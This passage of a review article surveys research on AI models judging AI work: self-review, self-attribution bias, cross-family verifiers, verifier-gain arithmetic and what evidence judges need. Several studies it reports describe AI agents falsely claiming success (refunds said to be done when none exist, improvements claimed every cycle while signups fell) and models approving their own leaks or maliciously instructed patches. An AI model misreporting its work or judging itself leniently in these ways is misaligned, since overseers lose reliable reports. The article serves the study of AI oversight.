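Song excluded the third run of the single self-review because 92% of its fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's real output. That run had scored only 19.4, and leaving it out raised the average for a single self-review from 24.5 to 27.1. With the run included, the fresh session would have been significantly ahead of all three alternatives across the runs, but its apparent superiority over a single self-review would have depended on data that nobody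 can verify.

Even the comparison with the second look is complicated by language, because the model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh ones. It may review better in English, but the scoring program may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage by matching keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors. Song did not measure either effect.

Song suggests that the second look does badly because it adds noise. But the second look reported about as many faults per piece as the single self-review (5.5 against 5.6), and fewer of them were right.

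All four kinds of review missed most of the planted errors, and the best recall was 28.3%. Of the errors that Song classed as critical, the fresh session given only the work found 40% and the single self-review found 32%, but Song did not test this difference for significance. The true precision may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because reviewers got no credit for finding real faults that Song had not planted. The study had no human reviewer for comparison.

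Song also used fresh sessions to review the paper. One found 15 errors, including two mismatches between the abstract and the results. A later one found 10 mistakes in the references, including several invented authors. The first version of the paper still appeared with the false statement about the ranking.

A fresh session at least takes little computation. Song estimates that it processes about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 50,000 or more in a typical session that produced the work. On this evidence, a fresh session is the better choice for someone who has already done one self-review and wants a second review.

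### A stronger test with ten models

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Self-Attribution Bias* that the conversation itself distorts judgment. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, a model wrote a patch (a small change to a program) to fix a reported bug, then rated the patch's correctness. Software tests established whether the patch worked. The model gave its rating in the same reply as the patch, in the next reply, or in a new context where the patch appeared in a user's message.

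Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 |
| Next reply in the same conversation | 0.92 |
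| Same reply as the patch | 0.89 |

The drop came mainly from failing patches, which got higher ratings when the model judged them in the conversation that had produced them. Ratings of working patches changed less. The effect could be severe in safety tests. In one, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action.

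In this task, the bias appeared when a model judged work it had actually produced, in the same conversation where it had produced it. Belief about authorship was not the only cause, since telling a model in a new context that it had written the patch moved the average rating by no more than about half a point out of 10. Placing a patch in the model's own turn was also not enough to cause the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own earlier output, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a same-conversation judge on ready-made examples may therefore think it much more reliable than it will be in use.

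Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. This is surprising because Tsui found only a small blind spot in reasoning models, but the two experiments measure different things. A model may be good at correcting itself while working out an answer and still rate the finished answer too generously.

A new context clearly helped here, but Song found that it had no clear advantage over a single self-review. One likely reason for the difference is that these models could tell good patches from bad ones almost perfectly once the conversation was gone, so the conversation was the main obstacle. In Song's test, Claude Opus 4.6 missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors even in a fresh session, so most of its failures must have had another cause. Searching a whole document for unknown faults is also harder than rating one patch.

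Khullar and colleagues tested only short, simple exchanges. Anchoring might be worse in long sessions, where an agent works for hours and its context fills with plans, failed attempts and explanations.

### Preference for familiar text

Even in a fresh session, a model judging its own work is still reading text that it generated. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and that models' ability to do this was linked to their preference for it. Research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) suggests that part of the reason may be perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Models tend to give higher marks to text they find predictable, which usually includes their own output. The same research finds that judges also favour work from their own model family, so using a sibling model as the judge may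 not remove the preference.

The size of this bias is hard to measure, because a model that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgment that stands in for the answer's true quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the further problem that a model will probably misjudge answers to a question it got wrong, whoever wrote them. So the paper compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability. It counts only the excess as self-preference and attributes the rest to lack of knowledge.

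In the coding test by Khullar and colleagues, any preference for familiar text must have done little harm, since models rated their own patches with almost perfect accuracy in a new context. It could matter more for essays, designs and other work that no test can check. The preference is in the model's weights, so a developer has to change the model to remove it.

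## When a different model makes a better judge

If a preference is in a model's weights, another copy of that model will share it, which is one reason to use a different model as the judge. A model with different training may also have knowledge that the generator lacks. But the new judge will have its own faults, so the developer needs to know how much wrong work it accepts and how much correct work it rejects.

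### The arithmetic of filtering

Write p for the share of the generator's answers that are correct, t for the judge's true acceptance rate and f for its false acceptance rate. In this notation, the earlier formula for the share of accepted answers that are correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Verifier gain is this share minus p, which simplifies to

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

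The factor t − f shows why the gain is positive only if t exceeds f.

Often the generator keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. The judge accepts a share pt + (1 − p)f of all answers, so the generator needs 1 / (pt + (1 − p)f) attempts on average if every attempt has the same chance of success. The table compares a strict and a lenient judge, both with t = 0.9, for a generator with p = 0.6.

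| | Strict judge, f = 0.2 | Lenient judge, f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that are correct | 87.1% | 69.2% |
| Verifier gain | 27.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Attempts per accepted answer | 1.61 | 1.28 |
| Attempts per correct accepted answer | 1.85 | 1.85 |

Someone who compares only the computing bills will pick the lenient judge, which is the worse one. It costs about a fifth less per accepted answer, because the generator makes 128 attempts for every 100 accepted answers instead of 161. But 31 of those 100 answers are wrong, compared with 13 for the strict judge. The number of attempts per correct answer is 1/(pt), which does not depend on f, so the whole saving comes from stopping early when the judge accepts a wrong answer.

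The calculation assumes all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the generator always solves half the questions and solves the other half one time in five, so that p is still 0.6. With the strict judge, retrying until acceptance gives 100% correct answers on the easy half but only 53% on the hard half, or about 76% overall instead of 87%. The generator produces many wrong answers to the hard questions, and the judge has a chance of accepting each one.

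For a given generator, the quality of the accepted work depends only on the ratio of t, the share of correct answers the judge accepts, to f, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Checking an answer repeatedly can therefore make the accepted work worse. On a set of mathematics problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that a model judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Going from one check per answer to nine raised these figures to 95.5% and 53.4%, which lowered the ratio slightly. On graduate-level science questions, repeated checking helped because the judge accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

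A judge can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check other agents' work, and the share of valid solutions these programs accepted ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, depending on the model. In one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs blocked every deliberate attack on them but accepted only 23% of valid solutions. With p = 0.6, a producer facing a judge that strict would need about seven attempts per accepted answer, assuming the judge accepted no wrong answers.

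### Judges from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain for 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with checkable answers. The benchmarks included Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense, and exam questions in the natural and social sciences. The main comparison used 21 models that had gone through post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

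Each judge received a problem and an answer, reasoned about them, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". A model judging its own answer received the same prompt, which described the answer as a student's. This amounts to a fresh session, so anchoring on the earlier conversation cannot explain the results.

Models gained the least when they judged their own answers, slightly more when a model from the same family judged them, and the most when the judge came from a different family. The pattern was clearest for the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which gained almost nothing from judging themselves. The more problems a model could solve, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers from itself or its family. When judging other families, better problem solvers accepted wrong answers slightly less often.

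Lu and colleagues also tested whether verifier gain predicts how much the generator improves when it retries. They ran all 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The gain calculated from one round of judging predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three. A developer can therefore compare candidate judges without running the full retry loop.

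To find out why family matters, the team converted each model's solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how close two models' lists were. Judges accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. These findings are correlations. Some of the families are also related, since the four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. Counting such pairs as cross-family probably made the advantage of an unrelated judge look smaller than it is.

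Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning post-training. The training made the models much better at solving problems and better at judging other families' answers, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise, the remaining ones are mostly mistakes it cannot recognise, so a second check by the same model will add little. The team searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation fits the data, but it rests on a keyword search across four families that differ in many other ways.

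Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions that depend on recalling facts. Filling in a Sudoku grid may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. A judge that does not know the answer to a social science question has no easy way to check a proposed answer.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. They are much weaker than the models that companies now use as agents.

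### Being different and being better

When a strong model judges output from other model families, the generators are often weaker than it is and make more mistakes for it to catch. When it evaluates its own output, there is less room for improvement. Some of the cross-family advantage could therefore come from the judge being better than the generator, rather than from it belonging to a different family.

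False acceptance rates are also hard to compare because a strong generator's wrong answers may be more convincing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested 19 reward models, which score answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed more wrong answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than from one with 8 billion. The difference disappeared when each generator got its own pass mark, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

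Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated these effects by having six small models each judge wrong answers from all six to questions about medical images. The models judged in a fresh context, without knowing who had written the answers. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's mistakes were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

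This is the best evidence here that using a different model as the judge helps in itself, although it comes from small models and one kind of task. It also suggests that this helps because a model is unlikely to reject a mistake it would make again. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

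When judges compare whole answers by quality, the evidence for self-preference is less consistent. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias either way. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical test, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. Some of this preference may be deserved. According to research reviewed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), when strong judges prefer their own answers on checkable tasks, those answers are usually correct. A developer therefore has to measure whether a particular model overrates its own work, rather than assume that it does.

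### Whether to use the better model alone

If the judge is better than the generator, the developer could skip the generator and use the better model alone. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested this option with 48 pairs of open models on mathematics, knowledge, code and reasoning. Their reviewer judges the generator's answer and can also correct it, and its version becomes the final answer. In mathematics, adding Qwen3-8B as a reviewer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 33.2 percentage points, but Qwen3-8B working alone scored 6.4 points higher than the two models together.

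Each model in a pair took a turn as generator and as reviewer, giving 96 combinations. Only nine significantly beat the stronger model working alone, and the weaker model was the reviewer in eight of them. When the stronger model reviewed, the result was on average 3.1 points worse than when it answered alone.

The reviewers tended to follow the answers they were reviewing. One question asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The answer is 11, the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B left out 31 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 on its own, but as a reviewer it stated the correct limit, copied Llama's list, which stopped at 29, and also answered 10. On questions that the reviewer could solve alone but the other model could not, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 17% when the weaker one did. Models shown their own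 answers kept more than 90% of the correct ones, so the reviewers' errors came from seeing the other model's answer, not from the extra round of work.

Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer first did not fix this, perhaps because the generator's answer was already in the prompt. Choosing between two separately written answers worked better. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small program to choose using measures such as each model's confidence. This was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one and 2.7 points more accurate than the reverse, and it cost less than either.

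These results do not apply directly to a judge that only accepts or rejects answers, because it cannot replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But they show that even when a setup greatly outperforms the generator alone, a cheaper option can perform better still.

### Tests on newer models

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, ran a similar test on two much stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems, and each then reviewed both its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the program, could not run any code, and had to return a final version. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests:

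| Author of the program | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed | GPT-5.5 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 got most of the improvement by reviewing its own programs, which added 12.9 points. Having Claude review them instead added another 5.2 points, or six more working programs. Claude's programs got worse overall when GPT-5.5 reviewed them. GPT-5.5 fixed three that had failed but broke 13 that had worked, in one case by replacing a working method with one that failed.

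The stronger model working alone again did best. Claude on its own cost $0.23 per problem and passed 91.4%, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer cost $0.44 and passed 89.7%. The reviewers might have done better if they could have run the programs, or left a program unchanged without writing out a final version.

*Blind Spots* (2026) compares judges that only choose among finished attempts. The small model Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. A random attempt succeeded 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would have found a successful one for 85.0% of tasks. The attempts Qwen3.5-9B chose itself succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those chosen by Tmax-9B, another small model, and 64.6% for those chosen by the much stronger GLM-5.2. The order was the same on a second set of tasks. In this comparison, using a more capable judge helped far more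 than using a different small model.

Capable judges still accept a lot of wrong work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three current Claude models as reviewers of 90 patches for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests, and each model worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. No model accepted less than 45% at any setting.

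Over all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted 91% of correct patches and 59% of wrong ones, almost the same rates as the lenient judge in the worked example. About one in six Django patches that pass the usual tests fails the stricter ones. At that error rate, such a judge would raise the share of correct patches from 83% before review to 89% among accepted patches. The actual rate of false acceptance may be lower, since for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checks. The patches came from many public agents, so the experiment does not show whether a judge from another model family would have caught more wrong patches.

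### One review from each of two models

The previous experiments were about which judge to use, but a developer can also use two. The Cross-Context Review experiment used 30 pieces of work produced by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song extended it to reviewers from other companies, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Including Claude's earlier reviews, there were 900 sessions.

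As single reviewers, the other models had no clear advantage over Claude. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score at about 32%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 24% and 27%, depending on whether it saw the original request. Claude did best on the programs but worst on the tutorials.

The advantage appeared when Song combined two reviews. One fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference (p = 0.006).

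The mixed pair may have found more errors than two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because each model found things the other missed. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in the single review used for this comparison, as many as two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces where the mixed pair could be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That gap of 4.1 percentage points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Replacing Claude with GPT-5.4 for both reviews might therefore have produced most of the improvement.

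There is some evidence that the models notice different things. Two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of the errors they found between them, while a Claude review and one by another company's model shared 37–46%. But two reviewers will also overlap less if one finds more errors than the other. The headline figure also comes from Claude's best run. In other combinations of runs, the mixed pair found as few as 44.7% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found as few as 30.0%. When Song repeated the comparison on published data from older models, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage.

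A different model also raises false alarms of its own. Song used an automatic keyword search to attribute 187 of the new reviewers' 1,995 false reports to the reviewer's training. In 136 of those, the reviewer had said that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because the reviewer's training data did not cover it. A reviewer with older training data is likely to do this whenever the generator uses something recent.

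### Whether good solvers make good judges

Although capability matters, choosing the model that solves the most problems as the judge can be a mistake, as Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Who Should Verify?*. They used records in which four small commercial models each answered 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions and then reviewed the other three models' answers, giving 24,000 reviews. As in the experiment by Zhang and Shrestha, the reviewer's answer became the final one.

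On 1,000 of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 right on their own. Both then reviewed the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5, which had got 786 right:

| Reviewer | Right alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The two models scored equally well as solvers, but as a reviewer GPT-5.4-mini raised the generator's accuracy above what either model could do alone, while the other, from the generator's own family, lowered it. The model from the same family corrected slightly more errors than GPT-5.4-mini but spoiled nearly twice as many right answers, so its problem was not excessive leniency.

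Bui and Mai then compared two ways of choosing a reviewer for each of the four generators, with no review as an option. Choosing by solo scores gave an average accuracy of 76.75% on new questions. Choosing by the accuracy of the final answers on a separate set of questions gave 79.69%. The second method chose no review for two of the four generators. The questions were selected to make models disagree, so the choice of reviewer may matter less on ordinary questions.

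*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) suggests that a model too small to find a difficult proof may still be able to check it, although smaller judges were up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. Lu and colleagues likewise found that mathematics is easier to check than to solve.

The safest approach is to test each candidate judge on the generator's actual work, with correct answers to compare against. This doesn't require a correct answer for every question, because questions on which every option gives the same final answer cannot affect the choice. Bui and Mai needed correct answers to only about 223 of 700 questions, on average, to find an option within one percentage point of the best.

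However, such a test only ranks the options. Bui and Mai also compared two ways of producing the figures in 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods disagreed on five reports, and both were wrong on all five, so checking those five was enough to prove an exact tie. When Bui and Mai recalculated the other 43, they found that the methods had agreed on the wrong figure in 35.

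## What the judge must be able to see

Even a capable judge from an unrelated model family may lack a fact it needs to assess an answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that looked up three passages to answer a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages did not give enough information. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. Once the judge also had the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

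If the passages had contained nothing about cost, the same answer would have been correct. A judge that reads only the answer gets the same input in both cases, so any verdict it gives will be wrong in one of them. A more capable model can only make a better guess about which case is more likely.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much this matters by having three models judge whether documents supported 1,100 claims, with and without access to the documents. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good work a judge accepts and the share of bad work it rejects. In the earlier notation this is (t + 1 − f) / 2, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. This means t exceeded f by at most 17.4 percentage points without the documents and by at least 55 with them. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17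 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the documents all three judges scored within 2.2 points of each other.

### Four kinds of evidence

A judge may have the work alone, the requirements, tools, or the outcome in the world. The requirements include the request, any rules the work must follow, and any source it must agree with. Tools let the judge run the work or look things up. The outcome is what happens once people use the work. For the shop's delivery-address page, each kind of evidence could reveal a different fault:

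| What the judge has | A fault it could find |
|---|---|
| The work alone | Two parts of the code contradict each other |
| The requirements | The page has no field for the postcode, which the manager asked for |
| Tools | Pressing "save" does not change the customer database |
| The outcome | Parcels still go to the old address |

Rajasekaran's evaluator had the requirements and could operate the running program, but it had no evidence from real users. Evidence of outcomes usually arrives last and takes the most effort to collect, so most judges work without it.

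### Revising on a critic's advice

A critic that lacks evidence can do more harm than just missing faults, because the generator acts on its complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 answers to instructions with 1,664 constraints on format, length, keywords and the like, all of which an ordinary program could check. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote the answers and revised them once, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic. The program then counted how many constraints the revised answers met.

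One critic saw only the answer, and another also saw the instructions. For comparison, the team told the generator to revise without a critic's report. In another condition, the checking program gave the generator a report listing exactly the constraints that had failed.

The team repeated the experiment on factual questions and on mathematical word problems, using only Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. The uninformed critic saw the factual questions but not the source text containing the answers. For the word problems, it saw the worked solution but not the problem itself.

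| After one round of revision | Constraints met | Factual answers correct | Mathematics solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed critic | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed critic | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instructions, the uninformed critic made the answers much worse. After reading its reports, the generator fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken constraints, the critic had wrongly reported 185 as unmet, and the generator broke the other 146 while changing something else. In a test of repeated rounds on 300 of the answers, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

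The informed critic raised the share to 88%, but the bare request to revise raised it to 87%. The generator could reread the instructions, so it could find many of the faults without help. The critic's advantage was larger after three rounds, at about 93% against 90%. But the 93% came from pooling three reviews per answer, and a single review gave only 87%.

In mathematics, the bare request was by far the worst option. The generator spoiled 69 of its 265 correct solutions, and accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that rereading an instruction gives a model something to check its answer against, while rereading a finished calculation gives it nothing new, so it changes answers that were already right. The design probably contributed too, because the generator left an answer alone if a critic reported no fault, but the bare request made it revise every answer. Even a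 poor critic can therefore protect some correct work when it reports no fault.

The perfect report gives an upper bound on what more accurate fault-finding could have achieved on the instructions. It never lists a constraint as a failure when the answer already meets it, which no real critic can guarantee. With this report, the generator met only 90% of the constraints, about two points more than with the informed critic. A better critic could have closed that gap, but the generator could not repair the remaining failures even when it knew exactly what was wrong.

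The bound does not hold for the other two datasets, where the perfect report only marked an answer as wrong, because a critic that explains the fault can do better. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the informed critic, it raised accuracy by about 16 points on the factual questions and 6 on mathematics, compared with about 4 and 3 for the perfect report. So the choice of model mattered a great deal once the critic had the evidence. Without the evidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the answers worse on all three datasets, although the small drop in mathematics could have been due to chance.

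Developers are more likely to hide the rules from a critic by mistake than to hide the whole request. This happens when they put the rules in a system prompt, the generator's standing instructions, and show the critic only the user's message. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by removing the constraints from the request before the critic saw it, and the share of constraints met fell by 8 points.

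The generators in these experiments were small, and a stronger one might ignore more of the bad advice. Before the runs, the team also committed to many predictions derived from a theory of control systems. Only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets. The prediction that uninformed critics would cause harm was one of the 32, and the harm appeared with both critic models.

### Choosing the material

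More context does not always help a judge. In Song's experiment, a fresh session that also saw the original request scored slightly lower than one that saw only the work. Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect on factual questions. A judge that saw only the answer wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers. Adding the question raised this to 54%, while a judge with the source text flagged 15%. Perhaps the question led the judge to form its own answer and compare the given one with it, though the prompts also differed in wording. A list of what counts as a fault was more useful than the question. In a test on answers drawn from retrieved passages, such a list reduced false complaints more than anything else the team added.

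A reference answer can also mislead the judge. Two good summaries of the same news article can include different facts. A judge of news summaries had a balanced accuracy of 76.9% when given the article, 55.2% when given a human-written summary instead, and 61.8% when given both. It tended to treat true sentences as errors if the human-written summary did not cover them. On questions with one correct answer, the reference answer worked better than the source text (91.9% against 85.2%).

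The judge also needs only a small part of the source. With just the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. The judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source, 20.9 with an unrelated document, and 7.5 with the right source.

A tool helps a judge only as much as the evidence it returns. You et al. compared judges that run extra checks, often with tools, to judges that only reason, using pairs of finished answers. On one benchmark, the best judge with extra checks scored 83.7% and the best reasoning judge 73.9%. On another, the reasoning judge scored slightly higher, 67.7% to 66.7%. When *CaseFacts* (2026) gave a model web search to check claims about US Supreme Court decisions, the accuracy of its verdicts fell from 60.0% to 57.4%. The searches sometimes returned irrelevant cases.

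The evidence may also be correct but add nothing. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a judge decided whether mathematical statements written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, matched the original statements in ordinary language. Its accuracy was almost unchanged with machine-checked evidence, at 84.0% compared with 84.5% without it, because the judge had already flagged most of the same errors.

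A judge may also fail to use the evidence it has. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. In many of the cases where a judge gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, it had just listed the evidence for the other side.

### Reading the transcript or checking the record

An agent's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. A program had checked whether each one left the company's records in the required state. When an airline or retail agent failed, it still claimed success 45–48% of the time, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one.

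Advani then asked five models to tell these false claims from real successes by reading the transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise it. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of success. Newer models may do better than the ones tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much simpler program, trained to recognise word patterns in the transcripts, reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. But when Advani set it to flag a tenth of the conversations, half of its alarms were false.

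The program that checked the database did not have to interpret transcripts, because it compared the records directly with what the task required. A developer who can write such a check will usually gain more from it than from a better judge.

False claims of success were also much rarer when the other party could check. In simulated telecom support, where the customer could inspect the result independently, they made up 3% of failures. This comparison rests on a single domain with 15 such cases, so other differences between the tasks may explain the lower rate.

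### When success depends on how people respond

No database check can establish in advance whether a new web page will attract more customers. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied a long-running agent that edited a website to increase signups. In each cycle, the agent made a change and explained it, and an evaluator then accepted the change or restored the previous version. The study varied only the evaluator and kept the agent, its tools and the task the same.

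One of three evaluators relied on the agent's own report. Another, a stronger model, read the complete pages, the exact changes and its earlier verdicts. It was prompted to reject changes by default and warned that plausible decoration could put visitors off. The third accepted a change only if it increased signups among simulated users.

The simulator calculated each user's probability of signing up from four features of the page: whether it had a clear sign-up button, its size, the number of steps to sign up, and the length of its text. It used the same simulated users in every cycle of a run, so chance could not make a better page look worse. Park and Choi kept the simulator on a separate network that the agent could not reach.

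Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, making 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every one, but in 56% of them signups stayed level or fell. The table gives averages over the three runs, which began at about 33 signups:

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger model reading the work | 44% | 100 | 87 |
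| Simulated signups | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The 0% follows from the rule this evaluator applied, so it is not a finding. The stronger model's errors are more informative. Four of the nine changes it accepted reduced signups, and it rejected three of the eight real improvements it saw (38%). In one cycle it approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but they made the page larger, and signups fell by 23.

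The model's true acceptance rate was 63% and its false acceptance rate was 40%. That was better than accepting everything, and the final result was better too. But the model could not predict from the pages how users would react. It wrongly accepted some changes and wrongly rejected others, so making it stricter would have meant rejecting more real improvements.

Park and Choi then gave the agent a task where success was visible in the work. The page had to meet five requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes on this task and did as well as the evaluator with direct access to the result. The agent's own report was still useless, and half of the changes accepted based on it brought no improvement.

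The evaluator that used simulated signups also gave the agent the number of signups for each version, which might have helped the agent choose better edits. When Park and Choi withheld the numbers and gave only the verdict, the final result was 110 signups instead of 113. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from rejecting bad changes.

This was a pilot with one agent model and only three runs per evaluator. Park and Choi also wrote the rule that turned page features into signups, and the judge had no way to know it. With a different rule, the judge might have done much better or worse.

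Evidence from real websites suggests that the problem isn't limited to the simulator. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash try to pick the winners of 330 A/B tests from screenshots. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results. The model's agreement with the real results, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the tests with statistically significant results, kappa was 0.11, which could have been luck. A model that cost 2.8 times as much did no better.

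Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells such predictions, so it had little reason to want this result. Fifteen human experts also performed at chance level. If a human supervisor and a model judge both have only the screenshots, replacing the human with the model may make little difference, but running the test would help either of them.

### When to improve the judge and when to collect evidence

A better judge is worth paying for if the fault is visible in the material it receives. A developer can test this by giving a skilled person the same material. If that person can't decide either, the developer should probably look for more evidence before buying a more expensive model.

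Some cases fall in between, because the work gives a partial clue to the outcome. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how proposed changes to a machine-learning program would affect its score, and compared the predictions with the results for 269 changes. Accuracy varied considerably between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was best, predicting the right direction 82% of the time with an R² of 0.49, while Kimi K3 scored 69% and 0.13. R² measures how closely the predictions followed the results, and 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

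Under a simple statistical model, a judge's top-ranked idea improves on the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does, on average. For Claude Opus 5.5, that is √0.49, or 70% as much. This is good enough for deciding which experiments to run first, but Bansal and colleagues conclude that the predictions cannot yet replace the experiments.

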